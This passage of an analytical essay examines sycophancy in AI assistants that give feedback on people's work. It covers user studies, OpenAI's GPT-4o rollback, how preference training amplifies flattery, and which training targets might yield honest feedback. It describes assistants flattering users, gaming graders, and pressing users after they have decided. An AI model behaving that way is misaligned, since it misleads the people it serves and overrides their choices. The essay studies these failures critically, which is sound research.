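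People with the sycophantic version felt more understood than people with either of the other versions, found the conversations more helpful, and stated stronger intentions to act on the advice. The last result is some evidence against the idea that plainer advice is more influential, although it concerns only intentions, and the sycophantic version's advice was also more self-centred. People with the sycophantic version felt increasingly understood over the three weeks, even though the chatbot didn't remember earlier conversations.

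By the end, these people were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to close friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than for people with the neutral version, a small effect (d = 0.19). They were also slightly less satisfied with their social life than the neutral group (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), but spent no less time with other people.

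A sycophantic assistant might nevertheless replace some honest feedback from friends, because users may feel less need to discuss the problem again. In another of the studies, 592 people had one conversation with a chatbot about a problem. Those who used the sycophantic version felt more strongly afterwards that they had talked the problem through enough (d = 0.26).

Dropout is the closest measure in these studies of whether people come back. Among people assigned to a chatbot, 84.3% completed all 12 conversations, and the rate did not differ significantly between versions. Most people whose chatbot kept challenging them about their private lives still finished. But they earned about $12 an hour, plus a $10 bonus for finishing, and many might have stopped much sooner without the money.

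The comparison could also have missed a difference that matters. With roughly 350 people per version, it had about a four-in-five chance of detecting an eight-percentage-point gap in dropout, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Much smaller weekly gaps add up over time. Suppose that 98% of people who use a flattering assistant one week return the next, compared with 97% for a plain one. After three weeks, the shares of users remaining would differ by about three points. After a year, 35% of the flattering assistant's users would remain (0.98⁵²), compared with about 21% of the plain one's (0.97⁵²).

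Even then, it isn't obvious which assistant would have helped more. If everyone who remains brings one draft a week, those who leave get no other feedback, and users fix 36% of faults with the plain assistant and 24% with the flattering one, the plain assistant's users would fix about a fifth more faults over the year. But by the end of the year they would be fixing fewer each week than the other group, because so many had left.

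### Enjoying a conversation and learning from it

In an experiment published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in 2026, Braden Hall and William Hart measured how much people liked a chatbot and how much they thought they had learned from it. Lee (2026) describes the experiment in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, a Korean article whose title means roughly "it is people who choose the AI that agrees". Each of 438 people picked a relationship problem they cared about and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One chatbot validated their thinking, another challenged it, and the third was a popular model with its usual behaviour.

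People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. People who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, and they wrote longer replies that developed their thoughts further. Hall and Hart interpret this as people thinking harder about their problem.

Longer replies could also be a sign that people were defending themselves, since someone who meets an objection has to explain her position more fully than someone who meets agreement. Feeling that one has learned something is also an opinion about the conversation, and as Lee points out, the experiment did not measure whether people made better decisions. It covered one conversation on one kind of problem. Lee gives the direction of the differences but not their size, so it is hard to say how much enjoyment users would lose if a developer reduced the flattery.

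The popular model and the validating one had much the same effect on people's enjoyment and on how hard they seemed to think. Similarly, Naveed and Fain found that an assistant given no instructions flattered about as much as those told to flatter. Someone who switches from a standard assistant to a challenging one may therefore notice nearly all of the difference that Hall and Hart found.

In an experiment by Rathje and colleagues with 1,183 people, described by PsyPost, some chatbots supported or opposed people's political views with facts, while others only validated or disagreed with them. People enjoyed the sycophantic chatbots because of the validation, but the one-sided facts changed their attitudes. If the same is true of feedback on work, a developer who removes only the compliments could make the assistant less pleasant to return to while leaving most of its influence intact. Balancing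 the facts instead would do more good and might drive fewer people away.

### GPT-4o and GPT-5

Participants in experiments are paid to talk to a chatbot, whereas users of a released product return for their own reasons. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that such users seemed at first to like the GPT-4o update that the company withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI had given the update to some users in a small A/B test, which compares a new version with the old one using thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

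Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the updated model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the company's pre-release tests tracked sycophancy specifically, and it went ahead because users had responded well to the model. It completed the release on Friday 25 April. On Sunday, after seeing how the model behaved, it changed the model's instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the updated model as endorsing harmful statements, and OpenAI reported that it had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

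In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post about the withdrawal, OpenAI attributes the mistake to focusing too much on short-term feedback and promises to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That explanation is sensible, because a version can please people in a brief test and the company may still have to withdraw it within days.

The episode doesn't show whether flattery drives people away or keeps them. The flattering version was available for too short a time, and OpenAI didn't report in either of its posts how many people used ChatGPT less because of it or more after it was removed. The update also combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

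When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it described the new model as less effusively agreeable and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu of models. Many users objected, some of whom had come to think of GPT-4o as a friend, and within days OpenAI restored access for paying subscribers. This is good evidence that some people value a warm, agreeable assistant enough to protest its removal, but much weaker evidence of how many do.

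People who are content with a new model have little reason to post about it. OpenAI had said that April that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so even 50,000 angry people would have been only one in 10,000 users. People can also complain bitterly and keep using the product, or leave without complaining.

GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in its abilities and style as well as in how much it flattered, and users lost the option of staying with a model they knew. Some of the protesters may have been objecting to that loss of choice, or to the disruption of work they had built around the old model. A less flattering assistant might have drawn much less protest if it had been introduced gradually while the old one was still available.

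Total user numbers wouldn't settle this either, because new users can make up for those who leave. A developer could find out by randomly giving some users a less flattering version for several months, keeping everything else the same, and counting how many in each group come back.

### Intentions, choices and use

Most of the evidence so far is what people say they would do. Cheng and colleagues found that participants rated their likelihood of returning 13% higher after approving replies. Fortune (2026) reported this difference in ratings as a difference in how many people would return, and wrote that users "can't get enough" of being affirmed. The participants had no chance to return, so the experiments couldn't establish either claim.

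Conlon and Schwardmann's participants enjoyed the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less than the ordinary one. The appeal of validation may level off once an assistant already provides plenty of it, in which case a developer could remove the excess without losing many users.

A choice is better evidence when the person gets what they chose. Researchers at Penn State and the University of Toronto let people choose whether to receive an empathetic response from a human or from ChatGPT. According to Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), people rated the AI's responses as more empathetic and felt more heard by them, but preferred to get empathy from a human. They chose the human 57% to 62% of the time, according to Michael Inzlicht's website. The experiments did not vary flattery, but they show that people can rate one source higher and still choose the other. Low ratings for a plain assistant, such as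 those Naveed and Fain found, may therefore not mean that people would stop using it.

A comparable test of flattery would let people choose which assistant comments on a job application they are about to send, perhaps in exchange for slightly lower pay. The choice among Models A, B and C falls between such a test and a questionnaire, because people had tried all three models but gave up nothing by choosing.

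People's actual use of an assistant can differ from their ratings and choices because they usually open one when they need something. A rating given straight after a conversation mostly reflects how pleasant it was. A woman whose assistant noticed that her complaint was missing an order number may return to it a week later to write another complaint, even if she disliked its manner. She may also return to a flattering assistant out of habit, because it is already on her phone.

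People may also sincerely ask for criticism at one moment and choose a chatbot that agrees with them at another. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* cites a survey whose respondents said they wanted more challenge and correction from AI. One user quoted in Caddy (2026), *I thought AI's constant praise was annoying*, called a chatbot sycophantic and added that "it gives me dopamine hits".

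An assistant may be able to make people feel understood without agreeing with them. Tech and Social Cohesion also describes two experiments in which 1,035 American adults discussed their political positions with a chatbot designed to challenge them. One version was blunt. A second acknowledged the person's view and hedged its own, and a third did the same but also paraphrased what the person had said and asked questions. People who talked to the third version became less extreme and more willing to engage with those who disagreed with them. People said they picked the sycophantic chatbot mainly because they felt understood. An assistant might therefore keep some of the users a blunter one would lose if it first showed the woman that it understood what she wants from the shop, and then told her what is missing.

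## What AI feedback should be trained to do

Preference training adjusts an assistant until its replies get higher scores, so a developer who wants more useful feedback has to decide what the scores should measure. The scores could measure how much users like the reply, how little praise it contains, how well the praise matches the quality of the work, or how much the work improves afterwards.

### Approval ratings

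Most developers already train on approval ratings, and a reply can earn a high rating for anything that pleases the reader. The woman with the wrong headphones might prefer the reply that lists the details missing from her email, because she wants her money back, or she might prefer the one that calls her email excellent.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, provided early evidence that training an assistant on people's approval rewards it for agreeing with them. They compared pairs of replies from data that Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants, using 23 features such as truthfulness and whether a reply matched the user's beliefs. A regression estimated how much each feature affected people's preferences when the other features were equal. People were somewhat more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's views.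 They also tended to prefer truthful replies, so training on their preferences gives an assistant conflicting incentives when the user is wrong.

Later research suggests that the bias depends heavily on who rates the replies. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who found only a slight overall preference for validation, also looked separately at claims about morality or relationships that didn't deserve agreement. On these claims, users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, preferred the more validating reply more often than the less validating one, by 23.4 percentage points. In the Anthropic data the gap was 3.4 points. In a dataset designed to capture diverse values, raters from five countries preferred the less validating reply slightly more often, by 2.3 points.

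Even a slight bias can grow in training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benade and Procaccia, 2026) proves that sycophancy increases when sycophantic replies are overrepresented among a model's high-scoring ones. If 20% of the replies a model might give are sycophantic, but 30% of its highest-scoring replies are, training it towards high scores will make it more sycophantic, even though most of the high-scoring replies are honest.

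Deleting sycophantic examples from the training data might not prevent sycophancy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examines training on pairs of chosen and rejected replies that contained no blatant sycophancy. Agreement was slightly rarer in the chosen replies (5.9%) than in the rejected ones (6.4%). When only one reply in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that reply was the chosen one 10.6% of the time. The trained model still learned sycophantic agreement, from a signal spread thinly across the data.

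Replacing human raters with an AI judge has its own risk, because the developer has to choose which values the judge uses to score replies. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values, including supportiveness and empathy, that might lead a judge to favour sycophantic replies. They trained a small model with scoring guides that either emphasised or suppressed each value. Emphasising the values raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points compared with suppressing them. This effect is modest given that they selected the values to produce it, and values picked at random moved agreement in both directions. Still, a developer who adds "be supportive" to a scoring guide should check what the judge rewards.

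### Why a fix for agreement may not fix feedback

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would refine its training and instructions to steer the model away from sycophancy. Such a fix may reduce the form of sycophancy that the developer tests for but not other forms.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tried to remove one form of sycophancy from two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each model, they collected 512 examples in which the model gave in after a user suggested a wrong answer or doubted a right one. A model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, and the researchers estimated how much setting each weight to zero would reduce the likelihood of these replies. They protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary answers, then pruned 1,000 of the others by setting them to zero.

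| Measure | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers changed under pressure from the user | 57.4% | 37.5% | 51.3% | 29.4% |
| Positivity of feedback on work | 49.4% | 49.9% | 42.2% | 47.9% |

Pruning made both models much less likely to give in, but their feedback on mathematics, arguments and poems did not become less positive. Qwen's score rose, but this may be noise, since zeroing 1,000 random weights also raised it, to 45.9%. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that giving in and giving positive feedback share a mechanism. That fits the earlier finding that a developer can increase or reduce a model's praise without much affecting its agreement.

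The feedback scores are hard to interpret, though. The test comes from Sharma and colleagues, and in the version that Naveed and Fain used, a score of 50% meant that the feedback didn't depend on whether the user liked the work. If these scores mean the same thing, neither model was inflating its feedback for users who liked the work, so pruning had no such inflation to remove. Either way, a developer can't assume that an assistant that has stopped endorsing false claims has also stopped overpraising essays.

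Written instructions made the feedback less positive. An instruction to put truthfulness ahead of approval lowered the positivity score to 34.9% for Llama and 21.4% for Qwen. A milder instruction, to avoid being overly agreeable, lowered it to 25.3% for Llama and 29.1% for Qwen, but also cut Llama's score on a broad test of academic knowledge from 57.0% to 35.9%. Less positive feedback isn't necessarily more accurate, because an assistant can be too harsh.

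The pruned models also became less likely to correct their mistakes when a reliable source pointed them out. An assistant with the same problem might keep telling the woman that her order number is missing after she has explained that it's in the subject line.

### Less praise

A developer could also train the model to praise less by counting the praise in each reply and rewarding replies with less of it. This takes little work because nobody has to judge the user's work.

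But "It's fine, send it" contains almost no praise and would get a nearly perfect score, even though the woman's message still has no order number, model or clear request. The score doesn't reward the assistant for mentioning faults. It also penalises earned praise as much as flattery, so the assistant would not tell a beginner who had finally written a clear paragraph that it was clear.

An assistant could also learn to flatter in ways that counting praise would miss. On his blog, Sean Goedecke suggests that a model quickly gauges an ordinary user's abilities and offers "interesting-but-ultimately-unthreatening feedback". For example, it might tell the woman that her email is too restrained for someone with such a strong case, which sounds like criticism but would probably please her.

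### Praise that matches quality

The measure of excess praise by Vennemeyer and colleagues is meant to leave earned praise alone. It works in four steps.

1. A language model goes through the reply sentence by sentence and marks any praise of the person ("You're brilliant"), the process ("You thought through this carefully") or the outcome ("That's a strong argument"). It rates the intensity of each instance from 0 to 1. Adding up the ratings for one type of praise gives the observed praise, P.
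2. The researchers score the quality of the user's contribution, V. For a maths problem, V is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For moral reasoning, V comes from a published marking scheme. They also estimate the score to expect from that user, E.
3. They calculate the warranted praise for each type as W = α × σ(β₀ + β₁(V − E)). The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, so W increases as the work exceeds expectations but never passes the ceiling α.
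4. They subtract W from P, count any negative result as zero, and add up the three types, giving each its own weight.

Suppose a reply to the headphones email contains two compliments on the outcome, with intensities of 0.8 and 0.3, so P is 1.1. The email's quality is 0.4. With invented constants of α = 2, β₀ = −2 and β₁ = 6, the calculation for two possible writers is:

| Writer | Expected quality | Warranted praise | Excess praise |
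|---|---|---|---|
| Office manager | 0.7 | 0.04 | 1.06 |
| Beginner in English | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.20 |

Two of Vennemeyer and colleagues marked the praise in 1,000 replies as warranted or excessive, and the team fitted the constants in their measure to some of these judgements. They then tested the measure on replies they had held back. Given one reply with excessive praise and one without, it ranked them correctly about 92% of the time. Ranking by the amount of praise alone was right 85% of the time, and GPT-5.4 as a judge was right 70% of the time. When two veteran schoolteachers supplied the judgements instead, the measure got 84% right. The teachers agreed only moderately with each other, so there is no exact point at which praise becomes excessive.

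When Vennemeyer and colleagues added "What do you think?" to the user's message, excessive praise rose from 7.1% to 15.2% of GPT-5.4's replies and from 10.0% to 13.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Assistants may therefore flatter most when people want feedback.

The subject mattered even more. Excessive praise appeared in 53.9% of GPT-5.4's replies about moral reasoning and 41.9% of Claude's, compared with about 1% of Claude's replies about economics or chemistry. Simon Willison quotes a similar finding from Anthropic about sycophancy in general, in which Claude was sycophantic in 25% of conversations about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, but less often in other subjects. This makes the target harder to use, because quality is hardest to score in the subjects where assistants flatter most.

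An assistant trained on this measure would learn to adjust its praise to the user's work, which would make the praise informative again. But the developer would have to change the formula to penalise too little praise as well, for instance by counting the distance between P and W in both directions. The assistant would also need to guess how able each user is. If it underestimates someone because of a few spelling mistakes, it could warmly praise her mediocre work without penalty. She may then suspect that the assistant is patronising her, which is the suspicion wise feedback is meant to dispel.

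Perfectly calibrated praise may also be useless. "This is a below-average complaint" is accurate, but the woman still doesn't know what to add. Vennemeyer and colleagues did not track what users did after reading the replies, so their measure can't show how much praise is best for anyone's work.

### How far uptake can fall

Multiplying the share of users who return, the share of faults the assistant mentions and the share of its comments that users act on gives a measure of how much the assistant helps. Comparing this measure for a plainer assistant and a flattering one shows how far the share of comments acted on could fall before the plainer assistant helped users less.

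In a hypothetical comparison, 90% of users return to a flattering assistant, which mentions 50% of the faults in their drafts, and they act on 60% of the faults it mentions. With a plainer assistant, 80% return, it mentions 90% of the faults, and they act on 50% of those.

flattering: 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.27

plainer: 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.36

Users of the plainer assistant fix 36% of all faults, compared with 27% for the flattering one, although fewer of them return and those who do ignore more of its comments. The plainer assistant falls behind only if uptake drops below

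0.27 / (0.80 × 0.90) = 0.375.

Users would have to go from acting on 60% of comments to fewer than 37.5%. None of the experiments with AI feedback on people's own work found a drop nearly that large, though none measured the share of comments users acted on with both a flattering assistant and a plain one.

That margin exists only because the plainer assistant mentions many more faults. The table shows the break-even uptake if 80% of users return but it mentions fewer faults.

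| Faults the plainer assistant mentions | Uptake it needs to match the flattering one |
|---|---|
| 90% | 37.5% |
| 75% | 45% |
| 60% | 56% |
| 50% | 67.5% |

In the last row, the developer has removed the praise without making the assistant mention anything new. The remaining users would have to act on more of its comments than they did when it flattered them to make up for the users who left. The main weakness of training for less praise is that it could drive users away and make those who stay act on fewer comments, without changing what the assistant mentions, which has the most room for improvement.

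The calculation treats every fault as equally important and every comment as correct. It also assumes that people who leave fix nothing.

### Improvement in the user's work

A developer could instead score a reply by how much the user's work improves after she reads it. Graders who don't know which reply she got would compare her first draft with her final one. Where possible, the developer would use a real result, such as whether the shop refunded her. Training would then reward the assistant for a compliment only if the compliment helped her revise. It would also reward the assistant for mentioning the order number, because adding the number makes the email better.

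One user's improvement is a noisy score for the feedback, because she might have noticed the missing number herself when she reread the draft. Developers would have to randomly vary the replies to many similar drafts and compare the average improvement. They could then train a second model to predict which comments lead to improvement, as they now train one to predict which replies people will prefer.

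This target has loopholes too. An assistant that rewrites the whole email will improve it more than an assistant that explains what is missing, but the woman may learn nothing and need the assistant again next time. The developer could close this loophole by grading a later email that she writes without help. If an AI does the grading, the assistant may also learn what the grader rates highly instead of what a clerk needs.

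The assistant might also steer users towards faults that are easy to fix. *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing* (Almousa, Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues, 2026) compared comments by teachers and six language models on paragraphs from three university writing courses. One student wrote about the things she and her twin both loved. The teacher asked how the details developed one central idea and who the essay was for, while Gemini pointed out that several sentences in a row began with "I love". Gemini's comment is fair and takes a minute to act on, but doing so wouldn't answer the teacher's larger questions. Almousa and colleagues found that none of the models adapted its comments to the stage of the draft and the student's performance as well as the teachers did.

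Despite these problems, improvement is the best of the four targets because it is the only one that depends on whether the feedback helped. Keeping the measure of excess praise as a check would be sensible, since training could reinforce flattery if it gets people to revise.

#### The case against rewarding uptake

Uptake is easier to measure than improvement because a program can check within minutes whether the user carried out each suggestion. But a developer who rewards uptake trains the assistant to be persuasive, whether or not its advice is right.

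Suppose that two assistants each make ten suggestions, and that users can't tell good ones from bad.

| Assistant | Sound suggestions | Uptake | Sound changes | Harmful changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 9 of 10 | 50% | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Persuasive | 5 of 10 | 80% | 4 | 4 |

Users act on far more of the persuasive assistant's advice than the careful one's. But if a harmful change does as much damage as a sound one does good, the persuasive assistant's users end up where they started, while the careful assistant's users are four sound changes better off. The example is invented, but many of the students in the experiment by Tao and colleagues did follow bad advice.

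An assistant can get users to act on more of its feedback in other ways that don't help anyone. It could suggest only trivial changes, since people fix a comma more readily than they restructure an argument. It could exaggerate, telling the woman that the shop will certainly refuse her refund unless she changes the greeting. It might also flatter her, if that makes her more likely to comply.

Uptake is still worth recording because it helps explain why drafts did or didn't improve, but it should not be the score that training maximises.

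### What developers say about praise and criticism

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. When OpenAI revised it in February 2025, it said it wanted assistants to act like "a firm sounding board" instead of "a sponge that doles out praise", according to The Decoder.

The October 2026 revision of the Model Spec is more abstract. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI retired much of its detailed guidance on style and organised the rest around five values, including honesty, care and human agency. OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that models need to use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation.

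The new Model Spec text rejects approval as a target, warning that a model which "optimizes for immediate approval" fails where people most need its abilities (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). In its example, which resembles the case of the woman with the headphones, a user might later regret sending an angry email. The assistant can raise this and help her think it over, but it should not treat its guess about what she will eventually decide as a decision she has already made.

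That restriction is also a reason not to reward uptake. Training an assistant to get its suggestions adopted would encourage it to keep pressing after the woman had heard the objection and decided to send the email anyway. Rewarding improvement has a milder version of the same problem, because someone has to decide what counts as better. If she wants to sound furious, a grader who prefers polite emails will reward the assistant for working against her.

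Mowshowitz regrets that the revision dropped or played down principles such as kindness and loving humanity, which OpenAI classed as matters of style. He contrasts the Model Spec's rules with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasizes character and virtue more. In the experiments on AI advice, a warm tone did not noticeably weaken criticism, so developers have little reason to sacrifice kindness for honesty.

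These principles don't specify how much praise a model should give a mediocre first draft. A model could follow them and open with two sentences of encouragement or none, and which is better depends on how people respond.

### The experiment that would help most

The existing experiments change several things at once or measure only one conversation. To guide training, researchers would need to independently vary the tone, the appraisal and the number of faults listed, and follow the same people for weeks.

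The researchers would vary whether the assistant's tone was warm or neutral, whether its appraisal was accurate or inflated, and whether it mentioned every important fault or only a third of them. They would randomly assign each person to one of the eight resulting versions. For every draft, the assistant would first write the full list of faults, then select from it, and then add the appraisal and adjust the tone. Versions that differed only in tone or appraisal would therefore contain the same criticism.

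People would bring their own drafts, such as job applications and complaints, and could send them without revising or stop using the assistant at any time. The researchers would pay them for answering surveys and sharing their drafts, whether or not they asked for feedback. Otherwise, the payment would hide any tendency to leave. They would record

- who came back each week,
- which of the listed faults each person fixed,
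- how blinded experts graded the first and final drafts, and
- how well people wrote at the end without any help.

The analysis would include everyone assigned to a version, even those who stopped using it. If the researchers compared only the people who continued, a blunt assistant that drove away the weakest writers would look better than it was.

The trial should last for weeks because users accustomed to flattery may discount honest praise at first, and some who dislike a plain assistant may get used to it. It should also include a ninth group with no assistant, to measure how much people improve just by rereading their work.

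Because everyone with an assistant contributes to all three comparisons, the experiment would need only about 800 people to finish for an 80% chance of detecting a small effect (d = 0.2) of tone, appraisal or the number of faults. Detecting an interaction of that size, such as a warm tone helping more when the list of faults is long, would take roughly 3,100 people. Developers with hundreds of millions of users could easily recruit that many volunteers. Researchers elsewhere could first use the data from Almousa and colleagues, which contain teachers' comments, grades and revisions, to check whether an assistant's list includes the faults that good teachers notice.

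If people given the inflated appraisal fix fewer of the same faults, developers should train for accurate appraisals even if users like them less. If the appraisal makes no difference but the longer list leads to better drafts, developers should worry less about compliments and more about omitted faults. If people fix more faults with the longer list but stop using the assistant, developers could train it to begin with the most important faults and offer the rest on request.
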